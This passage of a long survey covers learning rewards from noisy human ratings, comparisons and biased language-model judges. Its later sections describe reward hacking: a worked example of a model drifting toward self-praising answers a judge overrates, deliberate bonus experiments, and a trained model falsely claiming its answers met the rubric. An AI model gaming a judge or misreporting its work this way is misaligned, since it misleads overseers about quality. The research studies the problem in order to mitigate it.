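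For this class, a computer can quickly run all the usual subroutines of learning algorithms: finding a reward that fits the scores so far, predicting new scores, and finding the best policy under a given reward. Only choosing the queries is hard. The result also holds with noise. Brukhim and colleagues note that a similar construction works at τ = 1 if the learner may use roughly n² queries.

### Fewest queries or lowest regret

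An informative policy may also be a bad one, which matters if the learner has to perform well while it learns. Suppose two good policies are worth 1 and 0.99, and the learner has no information about which is which. A third policy is worth 0.55 if the first is better and 0.45 if the second is. At τ = 1, the learner can identify the better policy with 75% confidence from 182 scores of the third policy, at a cumulative regret of about 91. Comparing the two good policies directly takes about 18,200 scores. Half of these are scores of the worse policy, and each adds 0.01 to the regret, so the total is again about 91. Using either good policy 182 times, without identifying the better one, gives a regret of at most 1.82.

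Brukhim and colleagues generalised this example. For every d, there is a class whose query complexity at τ = 1 is between d and 80d. Any learner that identifies the best policy in this class with 75% confidence has a regret of at least d/128 on some reward. Another algorithm never submits the informative policy and keeps its regret over T queries below 8√(2T log T). If T is far below d², no algorithm can both identify the best policy with that confidence and keep its regret that low.

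### Contrived classes and human rewards

Nobody's reward function contains a code for the best policy. An expert whose scores carried such a code would already have to know the best policy, and could describe it instead. Human scores are also too imprecise to carry long codes if they convey only the few bits that Miller estimated. The low-noise results therefore matter mainly when a program computes the score.

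The volume is more relevant to human rewards, and it is positive for many plausible reward classes. Hanneke and Wang give the example of policies described by finitely many settings in a closed and bounded region, with rewards that change by at most L per unit of distance between policies. If every policy lies within ε/L of some point on a grid, the grid contains a near-best policy for every such reward, so γ is at least one divided by the number of grid points. This covers linear rewards with bounded weights. But with ten settings and ten grid values for each, the grid has ten billion points, so the class is learnable but the general method is impractical. Practical learning needs more structure, such as a linear reward.

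Some human rewards may be closer to the unlearnable class. If only one exact sequence of steps counts as success, as in opening a combination lock, nearly every attempt gets the same score. An expert who gives partial credit makes the reward easier to learn. Infinite-dimensional rewards can also have zero volume. In the model of Bhatia and colleagues, this happens when later directions matter as much as the first, because infinitely many directions then each have their own best policy. Their guarantee fails in that case because no method can learn these rewards.

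Policies that are informative but poor have realistic counterparts. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) notes that natural problems can also require a learner to weigh how much each action would reveal. A medical test doesn't cure the patient, but its result can determine the treatment. In *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) mention DNA tests for cancer, where the aim is a reliable diagnosis from as few tests as possible. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose such queries. One network estimates the probability of each possible answer from the results so far, and another chooses the next query. When the number of queries is fixed, the second network's reward is the probability of the most likely answer at the end, so it learns to choose informative queries. The method performed about as well as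 existing adaptive algorithms, without being given the relationship between queries and answers. But it must be trained on many similar tasks with known answers, and for human rewards that would require people whose true reward the trainer already knows.

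## Human raters: scores or comparisons

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) used simple factual questions with known answers to test whether people make fewer errors when they give numbers or when they say which of two items has the larger value. Daniel and colleagues had preferred ratings for their robot because a comparison gives only one bit. A learner can also turn any two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, but scores contain everything that comparisons do only if people make the same errors in both formats.

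### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A hundred people did each task for 20 cents, and chance decided who got the scoring version and who got the comparison version. In the scoring versions, people

- rated ten taglines for a product;
- estimated how much of a box a circle filled, for 25 circles;
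- counted the misspelled words in eight paragraphs;
- guessed the ages of ten people from photographs;
- estimated the distances between 16 pairs of American cities;
- estimated the frequencies of ten piano notes;
- rated how relevant 20 images were to the search term "Internet", from 0 to 100.

In the comparison versions, they saw the items in pairs and picked, for example, the bigger circle or the older person.

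To measure errors the same way in both versions, Shah and colleagues converted each person's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. In five tasks they counted the share of wrong answers, with a tie as half an error. Taglines and images have no correct answers, so they counted how often people disagreed. Revised figures later appeared in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016). In each cell of the table, the first figure is for comparisons and the second for scores.

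| Task | Errors, 2014 | Errors, 2016 | Median time for the task, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Spelling | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Images | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |
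| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |

In the revised figures, people still make fewer errors when comparing than when scoring in six of the seven tasks, but the difference is large only for circles and piano notes. The difference for city distances, the most striking result of 2014, shrank from 29 percentage points to three. Shah and colleagues take the remaining differences as evidence that people don't compare two items by first scoring each in their heads.

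The comparison versions of the tasks also took less total time. But if each item appeared in only one pair, they needed half as many answers, and one comparison took about as long as one score. In the task about ages, a comparison would have taken 6.2 seconds and a score 7.0 seconds.

### When a comparison is worth more than two scores

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the standard model of noisy comparisons in 1927. Each item has a quality, and a person prefers the first item if the difference in quality plus a Gaussian error of variance σ² is positive. If the first item is better by Δ, it wins with probability Φ(Δ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance 1 falls below z. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 replaces Φ with the similar function 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is easier to compute with.

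The Fisher information in a yes-or-no answer about Δ is the squared slope of its probability p, divided by p(1 − p). For two nearly equal items, p is one half and the slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), so one comparison carries

(1/(2πσ²)) / (1/4) = 2/(πσ²).

If the person scores both items instead, the difference between the scores has variance 2τ² and carries information 1/(2τ²). If the person compares the items by scoring each one mentally, the comparison has noise variance σ² = 2τ² and carries information 1/(πτ²). This is 64% of the information in the two scores, because the person reports only which score was higher. A comparison carries more information than two scores if σ² is below 4τ²/π, or about 1.27τ².

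As a rough check, suppose that all pairs in a task had the same gap. The revised error rates would then imply a σ² of about 0.75τ² for circles and 0.86τ² for piano notes, so one comparison would be better than two scores. For ages and distances, σ² would be about 1.4τ² and 1.6τ², so two scores would be better.

A fairer contest may be one comparison against one score, if they take equally long. With only two policies to judge, the limit on σ² then doubles to 2.55τ², and even a person who scores inwardly should be asked to compare. With more policies this advantage shrinks, because one score of a policy helps the learner judge it against all the others. If n answers of either kind are spread evenly over d nearly equal policies, comparisons give the more accurate estimates when

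σ² < (4/π) × d/(d − 1) × τ².

The limit falls from 2.55τ² for two policies to 1.27τ² for many.

Shah and colleagues derived bounds that also cover unequal items. With n scores spread evenly over d items, the smallest mean squared error per item that a learner can guarantee is dτ²/n. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, it lies between

0.0008κ × dσ²/n and (5/κ²) × dσ²/n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ)(1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and every quality lies between −B and B. Both kinds of error shrink like d/n, so up to constants the choice depends on the noise and not on the number of items or answers. Their practical guideline follows from this: collect a few answers of each kind to questions with known answers, estimate the noise, and use comparisons if their noise is low enough. But the bounds are too loose to show how low that is. For B = σ = 1, the factors in front of dσ²/n are about 0.00002 and 10,000.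 The calculation for nearly equal items gives a more usable limit.

They also estimated the true answers in three tasks from the responses of five randomly chosen workers at a time, and rescaled both the estimates and the true answers to run from −1 to 1. Comparisons gave a much lower mean squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but scores did very slightly better for spelling. The 2016 paper repeats these results even though it lowers the error rate for distance scores from 46% to 20%. Both papers report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between the distances estimated from scores and the true distances. If workers' scores order 80% of pairs correctly, their averages should correlate far better than that, so either a few extreme scores distorted the averages or this result still reflects the earlier data.

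The choice of pairs also affects the accuracy of the estimates. With a fixed number of comparisons for 20 nearly equal policies, comparing only neighbours in a chain gives the estimated difference between the two ends 19 times the variance it has when all pairs are compared equally often, because errors add up along the chain. Comparing every policy with one common reference gives the differences between the others only twice the variance they have with all pairs. Shah and colleagues proved that chains are worse by a factor that grows with the number of items. In an experiment with 140 workers per task, comparing all pairs worked best and chains worked worst.

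### What comparisons leave out

Raising the quality of every item by the same amount changes no comparison, so comparisons contain no information about the zero point. This doesn't matter for choosing a policy, since excess risk is a difference between two values. However, comparisons can't establish whether the best policy is good enough to use. For example, they could identify the best of a robot's grasps without revealing that all of them drop the box.

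Comparisons also provide little information about the size of large gaps. The learner can infer Δ/σ from how often the better item wins, but only if the worse item sometimes wins. A comparison carries 69% as much information at a gap of σ as at a near tie, 21% as much at 2σ and 2% as much at 3σ. At 3σ, a hundred comparisons have an 87% chance of all going the same way, in which case the learner can't distinguish the gap from one of 30σ. Under the Gaussian model, two scores carry the same amount of information about the gap whatever its size.

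If people never made mistakes, comparisons would reveal only the order of the items. A few scores can supply the rest, as Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, showed. Their method ranks all the items from comparisons and gets scores for a random few. It adjusts these scores as little as possible to make them rise with the ranking, then gives every other item the adjusted score of the nearest scored item below it. Suppose that quality depends on d features and changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. With m scores and a perfect ranking of n items, the mean squared error is of order

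m^(−2/3) + n^(−2/d),

up to logarithms. The number of features affects only how many items people must rank, not how many they must score. Xu and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers about the prices of Airbnb listings. For the same total working time, combining price estimates with comparisons predicted prices significantly better than using price estimates alone.

### Few levels, full marks and personal scales

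Real ratings differ from the Gaussian model in ways that can matter more than the size of τ. Most rating forms have only a few levels, so people have to round. Suppose a rater's impression of a policy is 3.3 stars plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, rounded to the nearest whole number. If τ is 0.2, about 84% of the ratings are three stars and 16% are four, so the average converges to 3.16, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error. If τ is 0.5, the average converges to 3.30. Some noise therefore helps, because it makes the share of higher ratings depend on the exact underlying value.

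Averaging ratings doesn't help much at the top of the scale, no matter how many there are. Suppose two policies would deserve 5.5 and 6.5 stars if the form allowed more than five. With τ = 0.5, the first gets five stars 97.7% of the time and the second practically always, so their average ratings differ by about 0.02 instead of 1. A learner that keeps improving its policies will have this problem because its best candidates all end up near the top.

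Raters also place the boundaries between levels differently. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies users who agree about the items but have unknown personal thresholds for each level. Going from two levels to k divides the paper's lower bound on the number of users by k − 1, so replacing a like button with five stars could reduce it to a quarter.

These personal differences can be large. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgments on a scale from 1 to 5. Individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts agreed with one another more when they made comparisons instead, but they still differed in how often they declared a tie. Some never did, while one did in more than a quarter of cases.

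When different people score different policies, differences in their leniency affect the comparison, and raters may also disagree about what is good. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports both problems for three people who rated texts from eight AI systems. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and their agreement was 0.014 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The systems' average ratings differed no more than expected from the raters' conflicting tastes, so other raters might well have rated a different system highest.

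A person's scale could also drift during a long session. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which studied ratings of the same material as text and as audio, found no sign of this, though people became faster with practice.

### Scores from raters with unknown scales

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that keeping only the order in which each rater puts the items throws away useful information, even when little is known about how raters use their scales. The proof assumes only that each rater gives better items higher scores. The scores can otherwise be distorted in any way, even by an adversary who knows the learner's method.

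In the simplest case, there are two items and two raters, and chance decides who scores which item. Each rater sees only one item, so the rankings are empty, and a learner that uses only rankings can do no better than toss a coin. Picking the item with the higher score is no better if one rater's scores are always above the other's. Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule can guarantee more than 50% success for all raters and items. Their solution is to pick the higher-scored item with probability

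(1 + w(gap)) / 2,

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and w is any function that rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1, such as gap/(1 + gap).

Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, give an example in which item 2 is better than item 1. The first rater would give item 1 a score of 1 and item 2 a score of 5, and the second would give them 6 and 8. If the first rater gets item 1 and the second gets item 2, the scores are 1 and 8, which favour item 2 by seven points. With the raters swapped, the scores are 6 and 5, which wrongly favour item 1 by one point. The learner is more likely to pick the higher-scored item when the gap is larger, so it picks item 2 with probability 94% in the first case and 25% in the second, or 59% on average.

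The proof shows that this always works. The better item's lead under each assignment is its score minus the worse item's score, which is negative if the worse item scores higher. The two leads add up to the first rater's score for the better item minus the same rater's score for the worse one, plus the same difference for the second rater. Both differences are positive, so the sum is too. If the worse item scores higher under one assignment, the better item must therefore score higher by a larger margin under the other.

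Wang and Shah extended the result to many raters by pairing them up and taking a majority vote, whereas comparing mean or median scores can fail no matter how many raters there are. They also used the method to order items whose order a set of rankings leaves undecided, and proved that this beats every method that uses only rankings if all true orders are equally likely.

However, the improvement over chance can be very small, and the method wastes information when raters do share a scale. In a simulation with two honest, perfectly calibrated raters, the method made about a quarter fewer errors than a coin toss, while picking the higher score would have made none. When one rater added a point to every score, the method made about 9% fewer errors than a coin toss. The theorem also assumes that people's scores and rankings agree. Wang and Shah say that this assumption suits careful work such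 as peer review, but may not hold for quick online tasks like those of Shah and colleagues.

### Ratings first, then comparisons of the best

A learner can also ask for both kinds of answer. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, combine them in a model called SCoRa, which treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. Let θ_a be the quality of item a, and let θ₀ be the quality of the imaginary item, which the learner has to estimate too. The probability of a judgment r between items b and c is proportional to

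f(r) exp(r(θ_b − θ_c)),

and the probability of a rating t for item a is proportional to

g(t) exp(t(θ_a − θ₀)).

The functions f and g specify which answers are possible and how common each one is when the items are of equal quality. If r can only be 1 or −1, with equal weight, the first formula is a Bradley–Terry model. If g is a Gaussian with variance 1, a rating is θ_a − θ₀ plus Gaussian noise, as in the usual oracle. With Gaussian priors on the qualities, the posterior has a single peak that standard software can find. The model does not correct for differences in how raters use the scale, because all ratings share one θ₀.

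They tested the model on simulated answers about 100 items. In the first test, each rating and each comparison used the same amount of the budget, and the learner chose items at random. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an equal split between the two all did about equally well, though comparisons alone did slightly better.

Fageot and colleagues then looked for conditions under which a mix of ratings and comparisons would perform best, and changed several things at once. A comparison now used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. They drew the qualities from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few items far better than the rest, and measured accuracy with a correlation that gave the best items the most weight. The learner collected its ratings first, then used the rest of its budget for comparisons, mostly between items with high estimated quality.

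Under these conditions, a mix of ratings and comparisons did best. The largest improvement came in a test with yes-or-no answers, comparisons that cost eight times as much as ratings, and items sorted into five known groups. With a budget equal to the cost of 100,000 ratings, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 for ratings or comparisons alone and above 0.9 for a mix. Results were similar whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget.

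As with large gaps, rating an outstanding item carries little information, because it amounts to comparing the item with a much worse one, and the outstanding item nearly always wins. Comparing two outstanding items reveals more because they are closer in quality. But without ratings, the learner can't identify the outstanding items and wastes most of its comparisons on mediocre ones.

These are simulations in which the answers follow the model, and the budgets are unrealistic for one person. A budget of 100,000 used only for ratings would give a thousand independent ratings of each item, and Fageot and colleagues admit that nobody would rate the same item so many times. They also suggest that a mix of ratings and comparisons could be more useful when studying an item takes most of the effort, as with a long video, because comparing it with items already seen then takes little extra effort.

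### Human judgments of language-model answers

Much of today's human feedback concerns text from language models, and recent studies show how noisy it is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of model answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This figure was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". If people never chose "about the same" and their errors were independent, 68% agreement would mean they picked the wrong answer 20% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that people's comparisons of model answers can be circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and that people were less consistent on harder pairs.

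Scores vary too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined widely used datasets for cases where the same person had judged very similar prompts and answers. The typical annotator's scores routinely differed by 15 points or more, though some of that may reflect real differences between the answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale never changed a rating by more than one point when they saw the pair again. Different people agreed less, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.69.

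Researchers often report the reliability of a single rating, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. In terms of the Gaussian model, it is s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the variance of the true values. The formula for the information in a score then becomes

−½ log₂(1 − reliability) bits.

The one-bit threshold, s² = 3τ², corresponds to a reliability of 0.75. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people's ratings of a model's interpretations of remarks had a reliability between 0.49 and 0.55, or about half a bit per rating. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts' ratings of AI counselling sessions had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales and 0.03 on a fifth. A rating on one of the first four scales carries about 0.2 bits, far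 below the channel capacities Miller reported for simple sights and sounds.

Daniel and colleagues' argument for ratings therefore fails for judgments like these. Comparisons are not necessarily better, however, because a comparison with a 20% error rate conveys at most 0.28 bits.

In these figures, τ² includes disagreement between people, so asking the same person again would remove only part of it. Asking more people helps more, unless they all share the same error. For audio, *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that moderate reliability takes three or four raters per item and good reliability takes about nine. If "moderate" and "good" mean reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.75, as is usual, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.25, so its noise variance is about three times the variance of the true values.

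## Language-model judges: errors that do not average out

When a language model replaces the human oracle, every repeated score comes from the same judge and so contains the same systematic error. Developers use such judges to score work that no program can check, such as stories and medical advice, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. For a policy, this becomes

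y = F(π, r*) + b(π) + ε,

where b(π) is the judge's systematic error. If a judge likes long answers, b is larger for a policy that writes at length.

### The floor under repeated scores

The average of n scores of one policy is off by b plus the average of the n random errors. Squaring this gives b², the square of the average random error, and a cross term that averages zero. The mean squared error is therefore

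b² + τ²/n.

With noise of standard deviation τ = 0.5 and bias b = 0.1, a single score has a mean squared error of 0.26. Averaging 25 scores reduces this to 0.02, with noise and bias contributing 0.01 each. Further queries can at most halve it, which would lower the root-mean-square error from 0.14 to 0.10.

A bias that is the same for every policy does not affect the choice between them. But if two policies differ by 0.1 in true value and the judge overrates the worse one by 0.2, the worse one scores 0.1 higher on average. With 136 scores of each, the learner picks the worse policy 95% of the time, and more scores make this error even more likely.

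Random errors can also bias ratings at the ends of a scale. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings from 1 to 10 for short stretches of behaviour, mostly by simulated walking robots, and added Gaussian errors truncated to keep the ratings on the scale. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 before truncation, behaviour that deserves a 10 gets about 8 on average, because its errors can only be negative.

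In two of the walking tasks, noise weakened the correlation between learned and true rewards more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions, which give the average reward of a cluster of similar situations. However, this correlation did not reliably predict how well an agent trained on the learned reward performed, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance.

### How large the two errors are

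In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table shows the main parts of the variance in the scores.

| Source of variation | Variance | Typical size in points | Shrinks with repeated scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 13,716 | 117 | No |
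| A judge's overall offset | 4,048 | 64 | No |
| A judge's reaction to a particular essay | 3,471 | 59 | No |
| Repeated scores of one essay by one judge | 1,877 | 43 | Yes |

So the noise in a single score was already smaller than either kind of bias. The table understates the bias because it measures each judge against the panel's average and leaves out any error that all 12 models share.

The judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human scores were still all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset does not affect correlation. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and also contain errors.

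Sunkavalli therefore also tested 11 of the models on four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained raters. The raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale. Every model scored the essays lower than the raters did in all four sets, by about 19% of the scale on average. The best model's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between the two raters in only one set.

Developers can reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, but moved no model's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000. Updating a model, however, can change the bias. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points.

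The bias may also depend on quality. In two of the four English sets, the models were harsher on better essays, which shrinks the differences between good candidates. One set showed the opposite pattern.

Repeatability varies widely between tasks. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual lists, a judge gave 86% to 90% of answers the same score in all five runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of open-ended conversations gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61% of the time.

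Even fairly repeatable scores may not rank similar candidates reliably. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports three rounds of scoring for eight successive versions of each of 39 tables. All three scores agreed in 69% of cases, but the top-scoring versions were the same in every round for only 41% of the tables.

Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) asked two small OpenAI models to judge each pair of good answers 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. When the models had to name the better answer, 13.6% of their verdicts disagreed with the same model's majority verdict for that pair. It took 11 repeats on average to recover the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. However, a stable majority can still be biased.

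### Why the judge's scores cannot reveal the bias

Suppose one reward function gives the policies values F and the judge's bias is b. If another reward function gives them values F + δ and the bias is b − δ, the judge's scores have exactly the same distribution, so collecting more scores cannot distinguish the two cases. If the judge gives a policy the same score every time, the noise is small, but b could still be large.

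If a trusted expert and the judge both score a policy, the difference between their average scores estimates the judge's bias b. But an expert with noise level τ = 0.5 has to score a policy 25 times to estimate the judge's bias on it with a standard error of 0.1, and those 25 scores would estimate the policy's value equally well without the judge. The judge therefore saves expert time only if the learner can use the bias measured on some policies to estimate the bias on others.

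A constant offset is easy to correct. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from essays with human scores and subtracted it. Using ten such essays reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167, and using a hundred reduced it to 160. Fitting a straight line instead of an offset reduced it to 154. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about particular essays, along with errors in the human scores. If the judge were updated, the correction would require new human-scored essays, or at least a comparison of the old and new versions.

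Alternatively, the learner can assume something about the size of the bias. For example, if it assumes that biases are independent across policies, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, then unlimited judge scores of a policy give as much information as 25 expert scores.

A third possibility is to assume that the bias depends on known features, such as the length of an answer. In the linear model, the judge's score is then

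y = x·θ + w·a + ε,

where w lists the features that sway the judge and a lists their unknown weights. An expert's score lacks the term w·a. If w is the same as x, the judge's scores reveal only the sum θ + a, and all information about θ itself has to come from the expert. If w contains only length, the learner can estimate both terms from judge scores by querying policies in which length and quality vary separately. This works only if length really has no value of its own. If people do want longer answers, the learner will mistake part of the true reward for bias.

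### Choosing queries for a biased judge

Having to estimate the bias makes each judge score less informative. With one feature x and one biasing feature w, the information about θ shrinks by the factor

1 − (Σxw)² / (Σx² Σw²).

The fraction is the squared correlation between x and w over the queries, measured from zero instead of from their averages. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the learner needs about five times as many scores. A query that looks informative because x is large may be nearly useless if w is also large.

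*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* turns this into a rule for choosing comparisons. It uses a Bradley–Terry model in which x is the difference between two answers' features. People prefer the first answer with log odds x·θ, and the judge prefers it with log odds x·θ + w·a.

The information about both sets of weights forms a matrix with a block A for θ, a block D for a, and a block C that links them. The information left for θ is

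A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

The "nuisance-adjusted" design chooses the comparisons that minimise half the trace of the product of G and the inverse of this matrix, where G weights errors in θ by their effect on the resulting policy.

The main theorem concerns a policy that maximises the learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. As the number n of judge labels grows, no estimator can guarantee an expected loss below this criterion divided by n for all parameters close to the true ones. The paper constructs an estimator that attains this bound when the number of human labels grows in proportion to n.

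The judge's average error depends on which queries the learner chooses, so correcting it in advance is not enough. For example, a judge might overrate long answers about mathematics and underrate long poems, so that the errors cancel in a mixed sample but not if the learner asks mostly about mathematics.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the features w. In practice, the learner has to estimate them from earlier cases that both people and the judge labelled, which adds a loss inversely proportional to the number of those cases. Estimating w can hurt the adjusted design more than an ordinary one. In a simulation with 960 judge labels and 960 human labels, the adjusted design did worse than the ordinary one when the learner had few earlier cases, about equally well with roughly 960, and better with twice as many.

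The paper also tested the design on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The test used 17 judges, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The adjusted design reduced the average loss by 29% relative to a design that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons but corrected for it afterwards. Using only the human labels gave a loss about nine times that of the adjusted design. These losses are relative to a reward fitted to other human votes. The two designs predicted new votes with nearly the same accuracy, 58.3% and 58.2%, so the benefit to users might be small.

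Most of this carries over to scores, although the paper did not test them. With Gaussian scores, as in ordinary least squares, the learner can compute the best design in advance, and the covariance formula is exact for any number of queries. But a constant offset cancels in a comparison and not in a score, so the learner has to include a constant among the biasing features.

### When feedback is wrong only in some situations

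Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers feedback that may mislead the learner in a share α of situations. There are two possible worlds, and in these situations each world's best action is the wrong one in the other. Comparisons favor the truly better action with probability ½ + e in one world and ½ − e in the other. Elsewhere the worlds are identical and comparisons are coin tosses. Gaikwad proves that after n queries, the excess risk in at least one world is no smaller than

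(g/4) exp(−nακ), with κ = 4e artanh(2e),

where g is the loss from acting as if in the wrong world. With α = 5% and e = 0.1, this lower limit is 0.4% of g after 1,000 queries. Gaikwad also argues that a learner that can recognise the affected situations can find the right policy by querying only those.

That second result does not follow from the model as stated, at least with two actions. Suppose action A is better in one world, and comparisons favor it there with probability ½ + e. In a second world action B is better, but comparisons favor it with probability only ½ − e, so they still favor A with probability ½ + e. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can't tell the worlds apart even if it knows which situations are affected. The proof assumes that the distributions differ. They would if feedback were equally reliable in both worlds, but then the learner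 would face ordinary noise. When feedback is misleading, the learner needs trusted labels from the affected situations.

Gaikwad says the analysis extends to scalar ratings if each rating in an affected situation carries information of order e². For Gaussian scores whose averages differ by 2e between the worlds, the divergence is 2e²/τ². If the bias exactly offsets the difference in true reward, the divergence is zero. Gaikwad describes simulations that would test the theory but gives no results.

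### How optimisation finds the bias

If the judge's systematic error b lies between −B and B for every policy, even a learner with unlimited judge scores can have an excess risk of up to 2B. B must cover the largest error on any policy the learner could adopt, which may be far larger than the errors on the policies that somebody has checked.

Suppose 49% of a language model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and 50% are bad, with a true reward of 0. The remaining 1% are mediocre answers that contain self-praise. The judge scores the good and bad answers correctly, but it gives the mediocre ones 1.1 when their true reward is 0.6. Its average error is only 0.005, so a test on typical answers would show almost nothing wrong.

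The model is then trained to maximise the judge's score, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger λ.

| λ | Self-praising answers | Average judge score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
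| 5 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 29% | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 89% | 1.09 | 0.64 |

At first the model mainly drops its bad answers, which improves both averages. Once few bad answers are left, it can raise its score only by praising itself more often. In general, if r is an answer's true reward and b the judge's error, the average true reward changes with λ at the rate

Cov(r, r + b) = Var(r) + Cov(r, b),

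computed over the current policy's answers. This is a case of an identity that Gaikwad uses. The average judge score changes at the rate Var(r + b), which is never negative. The true reward starts to fall when the answers no longer differ much in quality and the remaining ways to please the judge make them worse.

A new round of scores removes the selection bias that noise causes but not this error, because a judge that overrated the policy once will overrate it again.

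Wang and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise, and trained a small language model on the total. They tried four bonuses on each of two sets of tasks, and in six of the eight cases the total kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. If a feature rarely accompanied good answers early in training, the model took longer to exploit it. On a test of health advice, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

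This can happen without anyone adding such a bonus. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model learned to claim that its answers were correct or met the rubric. Answers flagged for such claims scored 0.83 on average, which fell to 0.42 when a language model regraded them.

### Fresh expert scores

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how often a learner needs to consult an expert. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert, giving written feedback and a score out of 100. When it scored the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but used on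 the order of 100,000 expert samples.

They then replaced the expert with a proxy, a judge about as capable as the model being trained. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps, while the proxy's scores kept rising. Stopping training before the expert's scores fell preserved only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans.

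Retraining the proxy at regular intervals on the expert's feedback about the latest answers worked much better. For stories, this achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and the full improvement with three times fewer. For research plans, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer. Updating only the proxy's instructions achieved at most 35% of the improvement.

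A proxy trained on the expert's scores without the written feedback failed within 200 steps of every update, even with as many expert samples as the version that achieved the full improvement for stories. This is discouraging for learners that receive only scores. In the experiments that updated only the instructions, choosing the answers on which the proxy was most uncertain, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random.

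Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was itself a language model, so the experiments show how to correct a proxy towards a stronger judge, but that judge's own bias relative to people remains.

### Several judges

Averaging over different judges helps to the extent that their errors are independent. If k judges have biases with mean zero, the same variance and a correlation of φ with one another, their average has a squared bias that is

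(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

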